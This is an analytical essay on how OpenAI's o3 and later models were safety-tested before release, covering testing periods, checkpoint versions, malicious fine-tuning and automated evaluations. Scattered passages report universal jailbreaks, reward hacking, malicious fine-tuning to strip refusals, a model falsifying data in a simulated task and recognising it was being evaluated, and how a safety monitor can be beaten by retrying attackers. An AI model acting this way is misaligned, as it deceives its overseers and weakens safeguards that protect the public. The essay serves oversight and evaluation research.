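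UK AISI has measured how much such work can add. Its staff spent two weeks improving the tools, instructions and structure around one unnamed leading model. The model's success rate on a set of practice cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. To reach a 25% success rate, the improved version needed about 13% as much text as a version with an unoptimised scaffold. By OpenAI's count, METR had about two weeks for all of its work, while UK AISI spent that long on elicitation in a single area.

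A 10-point gain probably would not have made o3 dangerously good at hacking, but it could easily have changed the result on a few of the 13 medium challenges, and perhaps on one of the hard ones.

### The government institutes

OpenAI did not state when the two institutes' early access to the models began, how long it lasted or what either institute concluded.

This was less open than the reporting on o1. In their joint report on that model, US AISI and UK AISI described their methods and results for biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. UK AISI does not appear to have published anything similar about o3. Both institutes may have given OpenAI detailed feedback in private, so the lack of a report is no reason to think they found nothing or did little work.

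UK AISI's trends report comes closest to a public result. It combines tests of more than 30 AI systems released between 2022 and October 2025, a period that includes o3's release, but it deliberately leaves out the names of models and companies. By mid-2025, the best models in its tests could complete software tasks more than 40% of the time when those tasks take a human at least an hour. That fits reasonably well with METR's 90-minute figure for o3, but the 40% figure may come from another model.

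One of its findings probably does apply to o3. UK AISI wrote that it had found universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards for many different harmful requests, in every system whose safeguards it had tested. If it used its access to test the early version of o3's safeguards, it must have found one there too. That may have taken minutes or many hours, since its experts broke one system's protections against biological misuse in 10 minutes but needed more than seven hours for another system released six months later. OpenAI may also have improved o3's safeguards before the launch.

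UK AISI says it generally tests model checkpoints through an API, which lets its software send requests to a model but not inspect its internals. It often cannot fine-tune the models, doesn't always build a special scaffold for them, and doesn't give them as much computing power as they could use. It therefore thinks it may be underestimating what they can do. UK AISI was describing its testing in general, so its access to o3 could have been better or worse.

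The missing government results matter most for biology, because OpenAI thought its models were "on the cusp" of the High threshold in that area. The two institutes were the only organisations OpenAI named as having early access to evaluate the models' biological abilities. METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs were testing other things. SecureBio supplied 350 virology questions and Gryphon Scientific helped to write others, but OpenAI ran those tests and judged the results itself.

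## Was the time given for o3 shorter than for other models?

METR had more time with o3 than with the OpenAI models it had tested shortly before. It had 15 days for o3 and o4-mini, compared with 6 for o1-preview in September 2024 and 7 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. OpenAI had given some outside testers months with GPT-4, but they were doing a different kind of testing.

### The published periods

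The compilation by miclchen covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its entry for GPT-4.5 matches that model's system card (OpenAI, 2025). The table below also takes the dates for o1-preview's red teamers from a system card (OpenAI, 2024), and two later entries from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Apart from o3's, the remaining figures come from miclchen's quotations and summaries of the original documents, and some could be wrong.

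| OpenAI model | Outside tester | Time | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | recruited experts | about 7 months | start of recruiting to launch |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | red teamers | about 2.5 months | first access to launch |
| o1-preview and o1-mini (September 2024) | red teamers | about 6 weeks | first to last access |
| o1-preview | METR | 6 days | access to end of testing |
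| o1-mini | METR | 12 days | access to end of testing |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | access to an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" | duration of the work |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | duration of the work |
| GPT-5 | METR | 4 weeks | first access to release |
| GPT-5 | Microsoft's AI Red Team | "several weeks" | duration of the red teaming |
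| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks | duration of the work |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | first to last day of testing |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | four private red-teaming organisations | more than a month | duration of attacks on the safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research | 3 days | duration of the testing |

The last column matters because the length of one evaluation can be reported in several ways. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025, delivered preliminary findings on 14 November, and dated its published report 19 November. One could fairly call this 10 days of testing or 15 days of access before publication, and METR called it two weeks.

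GPT-5.6 has two possible launch dates because OpenAI first released it as a limited preview and kept testing it before the general release. The four red-teaming organisations got access on 3 June 2026, 23 days before METR published its report on the model (apparently around the time of the preview) and 36 days before OpenAI published the system card for general release.

Calendar time also doesn't measure how much work people did. Google gave outside groups access to its Gemini 1.5 Pro model for "a number of weeks" in 2024. Some worked on it full-time, while others spent one to three days a week. A group that worked one day a week for four weeks would have done four days of testing, fewer than the 6 days METR had with o1-preview.

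### METR's time with earlier models

METR's figures are the best for comparing o3's testing time with that of other models, because the same organisation did broadly similar work each time. They show no sudden cut in April 2025. If anything, OpenAI gave METR more time than before.

The increase may be smaller than it looks, though. METR started on o1-mini on 28 August 2024, got o1-preview on 3 September and finished both on 9 September. That round took 12 days for two models, only modestly less than the 15 days for o3 and o4-mini. METR may also have learned things from o1-mini that saved it time on o1-preview, since the two were closely related.

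The series is also missing the full version of o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, between o1-preview and GPT-4.5. OpenAI (2024) noted in its system card that the American and British government institutes had tested a version of the model, but did not include their results. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, an overview from the American standards agency that housed US AISI, describes their access only as lasting "a limited period". METR published its own report on o1 on 31 January 2025, eight weeks after the release, so that date doesn't show how long METR had beforehand. METR may have had more time with o1 than with o3.

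GPT-4.5 was probably easier to assess than o3. OpenAI did not consider it a frontier model, and it scored below o1 on most of the company's tests for severe risks. METR ran what OpenAI called "quick experiments" on GPT-4.5, using a scaffold it had already optimised for o1, and estimated a time horizon of around 30 minutes. o3's was about three times as long. The ratio is rough because METR changed its tasks between the two evaluations, but o3 was clearly more capable. There was more to find out about it, so twice as many days did not necessarily make its evaluation more thorough.

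METR's 7 days with GPT-4.5 support part of the Financial Times story, because OpenAI released that model only six weeks before the article. But METR had less than a week with o1-preview, seven months before the article, so if some of o3's testers had less than a week, as Criddle's sources said, they were not the first to get so little time.

### Why GPT-4 is a poor baseline

The contrast between months and days depends heavily on GPT-4. OpenAI wrote in that model's system card that it "began recruiting external experts" in August 2022, about seven months before the launch. That date doesn't show how long any expert had the model. Someone who joined in January 2023 would have had it for a little over two months at most. The system card is consistent with the six months of testing that Criddle's source remembered, but doesn't confirm it.

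These experts also did different work from METR's. OpenAI asked them to probe the model, attack it and give general feedback. In the o1-preview system card, OpenAI describes red teaming as "open-ended discovery" of possible risks. A biologist can always think of another question to ask, whereas METR mostly runs a fixed set of tasks, so red teaming would probably take longer even if OpenAI treated both groups equally well.

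METR also tested GPT-4, and the time it had with that model would be a much better baseline for its 15 days with o3, but miclchen's compilation doesn't include that figure.

EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* calculates that testing time fell by more than 95%, comparing "6+ months" for GPT-4 with "less than 1 week" for o3. But the first figure roughly covers a whole programme of outside testing, and the second comes from some testers of one model. METR had 6 days with o1-preview and 15 days with o3, an increase of 150%. Neither percentage describes the change in OpenAI's testing as a whole.

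### Red teaming before o3

The comparison is clearer when limited to red teaming, and the time for that did fall. OpenAI's red teamers first had access to GPT-4o in early March 2024, about ten weeks before its launch on 13 May, and kept working on it until late June. They started on o1-preview and o1-mini in early August, five or six weeks before the launch on 12 September, and continued until mid-September.

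For GPT-4.5, OpenAI used tests derived from earlier red teaming instead of having people attack the new model directly. One set came from red teaming of o3-mini and another from red teaming of deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports. OpenAI said it did this because its models were still far from perfect on these tests. GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers on only 51% of the first set and 46% of the second, so the tests could still reveal weaknesses. But prompts written to attack one model may miss a weakness that is new in the next.

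The time for red teaming had therefore fallen from months to weeks by September 2024, and by February 2025 OpenAI was willing to release a model without new red teaming. Someone who had worked on GPT-4 and then came back for o3 could truthfully report a dramatic reduction in testing time, even though most of the reduction had happened before o3.

OpenAI again used human red teamers for o3, and their work included about a thousand hours on biological risk. That total doesn't show how long testing lasted, because twenty-five people working full-time could complete it in one week, while five would need five weeks. Without dates for o3's red teaming, it isn't possible to tell whether the decline continued, stopped or reversed.

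GPT-4o also shows why one group's schedule shouldn't be used to judge all of a model's testing. Its outside red teamers had more than two months before launch, but OpenAI's own safety team was short of time, according to the 2024 press report. Employees can also have more time than outside testers.

### After o3

METR's time rose again with GPT-5, to three weeks of work. It received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and the model was released on 7 August. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) called this evaluation "a big step forward". It highlighted the AI review of the model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. The extra week or so may have helped, but the report did not mention it.

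METR had two weeks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which is less of a reduction than it seems. METR had already concluded that incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose the risks it was testing for. It judged the new model to be an incremental improvement, and mainly had to check that this was true. A model that works in a new way, as o1-preview did, takes longer to evaluate than a slightly better version of a familiar one.

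The four organisations that tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month were trying to get past its safeguards, while METR was measuring what the model could do. Many of these organisations had worked with OpenAI on earlier launches, so they may have got more done in a month than newcomers would have.

Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, the shortest period in the table. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Apollo had high-throughput access, which allows very large numbers of runs, for only two of those days. It could also read the model's chain of thought.

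Three days of testing in 2026 could include far more runs than a longer period in 2025. For o3, Apollo had aimed for at least 100 runs in each of its scheming evaluations. Apollo later gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data about the welfare of AI models, and it did so in 17 of 10,000 runs. A tester who could do only 100 runs would have had about an 84% chance of never seeing this behaviour, however long the testing lasted.

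But Apollo did not think these numbers made up for the lack of time. In up to 51% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. A model that behaves well because it has noticed the test may behave differently elsewhere. Given this and the "limited evaluation window", Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Investigating why a model behaved well probably takes more human time than repeating the same test.

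UK AISI also had limited time with Astra. It measured how much the model could do without writing out its reasoning and how well the model could control what it wrote. AISI could not complete its tests of whether monitors would catch the model misbehaving during longer tasks.

Two days before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks to strengthen and test its safeguards. Apollo tested a near-final version, which may have existed only towards the end of that period. A delay for the company's own work gives outside evaluators more time only if the company also finishes the model earlier or postpones the launch after handing it over.

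### Anthropic's models

OpenAI was not the only company with short testing periods. The figures for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, come from miclchen and are also second-hand. US CAISI is the new name for US AISI.

| Anthropic model | Outside tester | Time | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | about 1 week | most of the work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | 7 days | access to launch |
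| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days | duration of the testing |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | US CAISI | 1 week | testing window, with at least 2–3 days of red teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days | testing time |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US CAISI | 1 week | testing window |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the closest comparison for o3, because Anthropic released it only two months earlier and METR tested both. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week, so it had at least twice as long for o3 and o4-mini. Some of the difference must be because OpenAI was launching two models.

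Claude Opus 4.6 is a more worrying case. Apollo received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February, 12 days after the first checkpoint, but Apollo indicated that it had less than 12 days for testing. It decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments it needed would have taken "a significant amount of time". You can't tell from the checkpoint and launch dates alone that Apollo had run out of time.

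### The periods nobody published

These comparisons all rely on testing times that companies and evaluators chose to publish. miclchen included only cases with an exact or approximate duration and warned that they might not represent the industry.

The unpublished testing periods could easily be the shortest, because a company has little reason to advertise that an evaluator had only two days. Suppose six evaluators have 3, 4, 5, 15, 20 and 25 days with a model, an average of 12. If the company publishes only the periods longer than two weeks, readers see an average of 20 days, although half of the evaluators had less than a week.

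OpenAI's reporting on GPT-5.6 looks a little like this. The company gave a duration for the red teamers who had more than a month, but gave none in its summaries of work by METR, SecureBio, Irregular, UK AISI and Apollo. METR's own report on the model lists in some detail the versions and information METR received, but also gives no duration. These evaluators may have had plenty of time, but the figure for the red teamers isn't evidence that they did.

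The bias can also run the other way. Evaluators have a good reason to mention a short testing period, because it warns readers not to trust the results too much, but those with enough time may not think to mention how long they had. METR stressed that it had "only three weeks" with o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI itself reported that Apollo had three days with Astra.

A table of testing periods also leaves out testers who had no access. METR lists no reports on the OpenAI models released between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, or on GPT-6 Astra. METR may have tested some of those models without publishing a report. If it had no early access to them, its testing period was zero days, and an average of the published figures would not include it.

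For o3, this problem affects METR's record least, because METR published figures for several models in a row. It affects the other testers much more. The American and British institutes had early access to both o1 and o3, so comparing their testing times would be a good way to check whether OpenAI cut the time between December 2024 and April 2025, but neither institute's testing time is public for either model.

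## Did OpenAI test the right versions of the model?

Criddle's sources also complained about which model versions OpenAI tested. Even after months of testing, an evaluator can reach the wrong conclusion about a model if the company later changes it, or if an attacker can make it more dangerous than any version the evaluator tested.

### The checkpoint dispute

In an article reproduced in Goldbach's *Need Longer AI Testing Time*, Criddle reported that OpenAI ran safety tests on checkpoints and later updated them to improve their performance. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told her it was "bad practice" to release a model that differs from the one the company evaluated. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched.

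According to the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the version depended on the test.

| Work on o3 and o4-mini | Version |
|---|---|
| METR's tests of autonomy and reward hacking | earlier checkpoints |
| Red teaming with images | several near-final checkpoints |
| Work by other outside assessors | early checkpoints and launch candidates, with no breakdown |
| OpenAI's automated evaluations | checkpoints during and after training, then the launch candidates |

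The complaint applies most clearly to METR's results. The 90-minute time horizon and the 1% rate of reward hacking come from earlier checkpoints of o3, and OpenAI does not specify how much earlier. METR started at least two weeks before the launch, so OpenAI had time to change the model. OpenAI also pooled the image red teamers' results from different checkpoints, so readers can't tell from the published scores whether the last checkpoint was safer than the first.

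The complaint does not apply to the results OpenAI got from the launch candidates, including o3's scores of 44% on real code changes and 18% on replicating research.

Testing checkpoints was also normal practice at OpenAI. The company wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it had supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. It also included a near-final checkpoint in its tests of o3-mini, and warned in that model's system card that the released version's scores might vary with its final parameters and system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model).

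It makes sense to test earlier checkpoints because outside evaluators can then start before the final model exists. If they tested only the final model, they would have less time unless the company delayed the launch. A sensible compromise is to do most of the testing on a checkpoint and repeat the most important tests on the launch candidate. OpenAI gave outside evaluators both versions but did not report which tests anyone repeated.

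### Which late changes matter?

More reinforcement learning can make a model more capable, and it can make reward hacking more or less common, depending on what the training rewards. If OpenAI continued this training after METR received its checkpoints, METR's figures could easily be too high or too low for the released o3.

A small fix shortly before launch could also raise a model's score considerably without adding to its knowledge of programming. For example, OpenAI suspected that o3-mini had done badly on the code-change test partly because it made mistakes in the format for calling tools.

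Late refusal training has a large effect on tests of a model's safeguards and almost none on tests of what a helpful-only model knows. Helpful-only versions of o3 and o4-mini scored above 20% in every category of OpenAI's long questions on biological threats, while the launch candidates refused every question about operational planning. A late change to refusals would therefore matter greatly to a tester such as UK AISI, which had access to an early version to test the safeguards.

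Adjusting the model's tone probably wouldn't affect its accuracy on virology questions, but it might affect how candidly its answers acknowledge mistakes. Changing the app's price or design would not affect any of these results.

OpenAI's final automated sweep of the launch candidates could have caught a large jump in ability, but small differences are harder to detect. Suppose two versions would each average about 42% on OpenAI's 108-question test of repairing lab protocols. If they answer each question once, chance alone could put their scores up to about 13 percentage points apart, at the 95% level. That is slightly more than the 12-point gap between the median expert's score and the experts' consensus score. Asking each question many times would reduce the uncertainty.

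OpenAI could have supported its claim that the versions were "basically identical" by publishing the checkpoints' scores next to those of the launch candidates. It does not appear to have done so, and without those scores outsiders can't check the claim. The claim is plausible for near-final checkpoints, but less plausible for the "earlier" ones that METR tested.

### One name, two models

OpenAI used the name "o3" for two different models, the December 2024 preview and the one it released in April. When ARC Prize tested the released o3 at its high setting, the model answered only 37 of 100 puzzles but got 82% of those right. Comparing that with the 88% the preview scored without the usual limits on computing power is misleading, because the 37 puzzles were probably easier than the rest. ARC Prize found that the answers that came back first were more often correct, and that weaker settings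 also tended to fail the puzzles the high setting never answered.

The December preview scored higher than the released o3, so a safety test of the preview might well have overstated the released model's abilities. But this does not settle the dispute about near-final checkpoints. Those may have been only days or weeks old at launch, while OpenAI had about four months to change o3 after the preview.

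### The promise to test fine-tuned models

The other complaint was that OpenAI had not tested versions of its newest models that had been specially trained for misuse. It had promised such tests in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first edition of its policy on severe risks. OpenAI wrote that it would test base models with tailored prompts and also "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", to find the "worst known case" for each kind of danger before any safeguards were applied.

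To keep this promise for biology, OpenAI might collect specialist data on virology, train the model on it, and test whether the resulting version could help someone make a virus more transmissible. Such testing is expensive. People familiar with it told Criddle that it requires outside experts, new datasets, engineers and computing power.

OpenAI had also promised to repeat its evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability. o3 was its most powerful reasoning model, so the promise presumably covered it.

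Criddle reported that OpenAI had fine-tuned only an older, less capable model for this purpose, and had never reported how newer models such as o1 and o3-mini would score after fine-tuning. The Decoder found one fine-tuning result in o3-mini's system card, which showed that GPT-4o could do a particular biological task after fine-tuning. OpenAI answered that there was no agreed method for approaches like fine-tuning, but that it was confident its methods were the best it could do and had described them openly in its reports.

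The lack of an agreed method is a fair reason for OpenAI to choose its own, but a weak reason to test only an old model. If a method was good enough for GPT-4o, testing o3 with it would have been informative too, even if other researchers would have used a different method.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made the fullest public case for these tests in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He noted that OpenAI was the only company that had promised to test task-specific versions, and called its vision "truly laudable and great". But after reviewing its public reports, he couldn't tell whether it was keeping the promise. He thought companies unwilling or unable to do the full tests could still make smaller improvements.

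Adler did not claim to have proved that OpenAI skipped the tests, which it could have run without publishing the results. He told Criddle that if OpenAI was not following through, "the public deserves to know".

Daniel Kokotajlo commented under Adler's post that he had argued for fine-tuning in 2022, when his team was starting its work on dangerous capabilities. He warned that the whole effort would be "worse than useless" if companies never made fine-tuning an important part of it. His colleagues agreed that they would fine-tune eventually and use weaker methods until then. Presumably he worried that weak tests would reassure people about dangerous models. "Worse than useless" seems too strong to me for tests that at least catch a model that is dangerous without fine-tuning, but an evaluator can't assume that an attacker won't fine-tune the model.

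### What OpenAI did with o3 instead

OpenAI used custom post-training on o3 and o4-mini, and gave the helpful-only model as its example. The system card includes no result for a version trained on specialist biological data.

Removing a model's refusals shows what it can already do, but specialist training can make it more capable. In a hypothetical test of 100 virology questions, the released version of a model refuses 60 and gets 25 of the others right. A helpful-only version attempts all 100 and gets 55 right. After training on thousands of specialist lab protocols, the same model might get 70 right. Tests like those OpenAI reported for o3 would have found the helpful-only score of 55 but not the higher score after specialist training.

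On 15 April 2025, the day before the launch, OpenAI replaced the 2023 policy. Version 2 requires tests that approximate what a realistic attacker could get out of the model. These tests must use a version that almost never refuses and the best available scaffolds. OpenAI now mentions fine-tuning for these tests only as an example of what to do "if the weights will be released". (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can train it further.) The policy's list of changes includes "more detail" on elicitation but doesn't mention that OpenAI had dropped the broader promise.

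Goldman and Kahn reported that Adler wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was still glad overall that it had updated the policy, and he accepted that people could disagree about whether tests of fine-tuned models are necessary.

The new rule has a reasonable logic. Customers could use o3 only through OpenAI's services, so an ordinary attacker could not retrain it on virology data. Under version 2, OpenAI may need to do a new assessment if it later lets customers fine-tune a model.

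But anyone who stole o3's weights could fine-tune the model without permission. Strong security controls become mandatory only when a model reaches High. OpenAI could therefore rate a model below High by assuming that attackers don't have the weights, and then protect the weights less well because of that rating. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is now rewriting the framework again.

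### The gpt-oss experiment

OpenAI did run extensive tests of this kind four months after o3's launch, on gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training the larger version of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

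OpenAI's researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions from public and internal datasets. It was furthest from expert level at repairing lab protocols, so they had o3 insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

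The biology training raised the model's scores substantially, but mostly by removing refusals and improving how it used the browser. The model still fell short of experts at repairing protocols. The hacking training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and no version could complete a simulated network attack without hints.

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, using a helpful-only version of o3 for biology. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge and did worse on their other internal biology tests. On four outside tests from SecureBio, the two models performed about equally well on average. In cybersecurity, o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss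 did not reach High in either area even after this training.

This comparison suggests that OpenAI's tests of o3 may have missed less than Adler feared, since they already included helpful-only versions with web access, and those two changes produced most of the gain for gpt-oss. But it doesn't show how dangerous a fine-tuned o3 would have been, because Wallace and colleagues did not give o3 the same training, and o3 was a different and generally stronger model that might have learned more from specialist data. Wallace and colleagues also warned that their datasets were fairly small and their scaffolds simple, so a determined attacker might do better.

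The paper reports its own experiments on a near-final checkpoint, which it describes as similar in ability to the final model. OpenAI used the release version for the model card, and the paper warns that the two sets of numbers are not exactly comparable.

### What METR found when it reviewed the method

OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review the experiment instead of repeating it, saying that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for this kind of training. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea (METR, 2025).

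METR received early results from malicious fine-tuning of o4-mini, among other materials. OpenAI had therefore applied the method to one of the two models it released in April, which weakens the complaint that it would do this only with old models. But METR does not date the experiments, so they don't show that OpenAI had the results when it launched o4-mini. In the published paper, the comparison with o4-mini covers only training models not to refuse requests.

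METR made 17 recommendations, marked six as urgent, and concluded that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth. Several of the recommendations concerned the lab-protocol test because, by METR's account, it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology evaluations on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. If specialist training could have changed o3's rating, it would probably have done so by raising this score. OpenAI also found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and reran all the models on a corrected version. If OpenAI used the faulty version in April, o3 was further from expert level than its score suggested.

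OpenAI only partly addressed the recommendation to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Even if OpenAI had published scores for a fine-tuned o3, outsiders still could not have checked its rating.

In discussing these criteria, METR referred to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI, which had to approve METR's review before publication, asked it to remove the reference. METR removed the passage, disclosed the removal, and said its conclusions had not changed.

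## Does automated testing make up for shorter periods?

OpenAI defended its shorter testing periods mainly by saying that it had automated more of the work. Even if that is true, it doesn't settle whether the testing was good enough. Software can repeat some tests with almost no extra effort, but people have to redo other parts of the work for each new model.

### What OpenAI replied

OpenAI cited efficiency gains from automated testing in its reply to the Financial Times, according to The Decoder. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are" (Jikguard and TechBriefly, 2025). City AM reports that OpenAI also cited its testing of "near final" models.

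Efficiency and balance are different defences. If automation makes testing more efficient, OpenAI can do the same work in less time, whereas striking a balance means giving up some thoroughness for speed, or the reverse. A later article in The Decoder combined the two, reporting that automation had helped the company find its balance, but Heidecke's quoted sentence doesn't mention automation. None of these accounts quotes OpenAI as claiming that it tested o3 as thoroughly as GPT-4.

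### The case for automation

OpenAI had a better case than its short reply suggests. It ran automated tests throughout o3's training, so the last few days before launch were only a small part of the testing.

OpenAI had also already tested a model closely related to o3. Its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published 50 days before o3's launch, describes a research tool that ran on an early version of o3 optimised for web browsing. OpenAI tested that version for severe risks before releasing the tool. In that card, OpenAI first warned that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create biological threats, and it repeated the warning for o3. By April, its staff therefore had a good idea of which results to watch.

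A fixed set of automated tests is also very good at catching late changes. When OpenAI ran its hacking challenges on a near-final version of o1-preview in 2024, the model solved 26.7% of the high-school-level challenges and 2.5% of the professional-level ones. The final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%. OpenAI could find this improvement by rerunning the same challenges, while an expert who had spent a month with the near-final version would not have known about it.

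Software can also repeat a test far more often than people can, so it is less likely to miss something a model does only occasionally. OpenAI ran more than 100 hacking challenges 16 times each on o3, for a total of over 1,600 runs. Few human teams could supervise that many runs one by one in a week.

OpenAI was also releasing models more often. Between February and April 2025 it launched deep research, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Six months of human testing for each would have required OpenAI to run several large programmes at once, probably with many of the same experts.

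### Scalable evaluations and deep dives

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework turns this argument into policy. OpenAI says that advances in reasoning let the company improve models with less new training, so it needs tests that suit more frequent releases. These tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, are automated and measure proxies for a dangerous ability. For example, a model's score on questions about failed lab experiments is a proxy for its ability to help someone grow a virus.

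OpenAI checks the findings of these tests with what it calls deep dives, which can include red teaming by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by independent organisations. When it announced the framework, OpenAI wrote that expert-led deep dives ensure that the automated tests "are measuring the right things". Its policy therefore treats automated tests as needing to be checked by slower methods.

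However, only the automated tests are compulsory. If a model's scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group can rate it below High without asking for a deep dive.

A weakness of this order is that a proxy can miss a dangerous ability, and the resulting low score is then a reason not to look further. For example, a model might do badly on written questions about lab protocols but be excellent at coaching a beginner through an experiment over several days. Its score on the written questions would give the advisory group no reason to study the coaching.

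A deep dive that doesn't depend on one model's scores could still find the problem. OpenAI promises "periodic deeper dives" but sets no interval for them. The system card for o3 and o4-mini doesn't label any work as a deep dive, although the human red teaming and the outside assessments fit the definition.

### Who did the work on o3

In most of o3's tests, people wrote the tasks, the correct answers and often the scoring rules, and software then ran the model and scored it. The table uses details from OpenAI's system card.

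| Test or exercise | Work by software | Work by people |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | ran each of 100-plus challenges 16 times and scored the results | chose the challenges and judged their difficulty |
| Two simulated networks | ran 30 or 16 trials in each configuration and looked for milestones | designed the networks and the attack routes |
| Code changes by OpenAI's engineers | ran hidden tests on the model's code | wrote the instructions and the tests |
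| Freelance programming jobs | ran tests on the finished work and averaged three rounds | wrote the tests, reviewed each set three times, inspected the models' browsing |
| Long questions on biological threats | used o1-preview to grade the answers | wrote the questions and marking rules; an expert checked the grader |
| Repair of 108 lab protocols | put the questions to the model | 19 PhD scientists answered them for comparison |
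| Biological red teaming | replayed the flagged conversations through the monitor | attacked for about a thousand hours |
| Image red teaming | produced anonymised answers side by side | thought up attacks and picked the least safe answer |

Much of the human work in the table needs doing only once. After the 19 scientists had answered the protocol questions, OpenAI could compare every later model with them. The hacking challenges and the hidden tests of code can also be reused. OpenAI could therefore test o3 in much less time than it had needed to create the tests.

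Red teaming is harder to reuse, because a new model may have new weaknesses. The thousand hours of biological red teaming produced examples for testing a safeguard, not a measure of o3's abilities. OpenAI judged what o3 could do in biology, hacking and AI research using questions and tasks fixed in advance. The system card reports no long, open-ended search by experts for dangerous abilities that nobody had thought to test for. The person who told Criddle about dangerous GPT-4 capabilities found two months into testing may have been describing that kind of search.

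Using a model as the grader adds another uncertainty. OpenAI adjusted the marking rules for the biology questions after feedback from a biosecurity expert and checked that the grader agreed with that expert, but does not report how often they agreed. The grader was also older than the models it was marking. This may matter little when checking an answer against a specific list of required facts, but more when the answer is correct but unusual.

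### The monitor that caught 305 of 309

The biological red teaming shows how well people and software can work together. When OpenAI simulated its new monitor on the 309 conversations that the red teamers had flagged, the monitor missed four. Recall is the share of unsafe conversations that the monitor catches, so

recall = (309 − 4) / 309 = 305 / 309 ≈ 98.7%

OpenAI can repeat this simulation whenever it changes the monitor, without paying for another thousand hours. With a sample of this size, the true miss rate for similar conversations could plausibly be between about 0.4% and 3.3%.

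That is a good result, but it measures how the monitor handles attacks that have already happened. OpenAI states in the system card that the simulation does not cover attackers who try a new strategy after the monitor blocks them. OpenAI relies on additional human monitoring for those attackers. Retrying helps an attacker even without learning. If every attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of getting through, 50 attempts would give a 48% chance of at least one success. A real attacker might do better by learning from each failure, or worse if OpenAI closed the account after the first few attempts.

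Recall also doesn't count false alarms, so a monitor that blocked every conversation would score 100%. OpenAI doesn't report how often its monitor would have blocked harmless questions about biology.

Software can also act as an adaptive attacker. During the 2024 red teaming of o1-preview and o1-mini, automated attacks reworked refused requests over several rounds to get the models to answer. According to OpenAI, o1-preview resisted these techniques 44% of the time and o1-mini only 15%. For o3, OpenAI reports scores of 100% on a set of human-written jailbreaks and 97% on an academic set. The models and tests are different, so the gap doesn't show that o3 was weak. But a high score on known attacks can't replace a test against an attacker who keeps trying, and the system card includes no such test for o3.

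### A low score may only mean that the test fell short

OpenAI's results for o3 are only lower bounds on its abilities, and such results are better evidence that a model has reached the High threshold than that it has not. A score above the threshold shows that the model has the ability, unless it cheated or the test was faulty. To show that a model is below High, OpenAI needs to estimate how much higher a better attempt could score.

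METR's 2024 tests of o1-preview show how automated testing can underestimate a model. METR first ran o1-preview and o1-mini in a simple scaffold. The models made sensible plans and wrote good code in a single step, but they struggled to use tools and respond to feedback, and o1-preview did worse than existing public models. METR then changed the scaffold so that the o1 models advised other models and the system chose among several options at each step. With these changes, o1-preview performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model in the comparison. They had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so the simple scaffold had limited o1-preview in particular.

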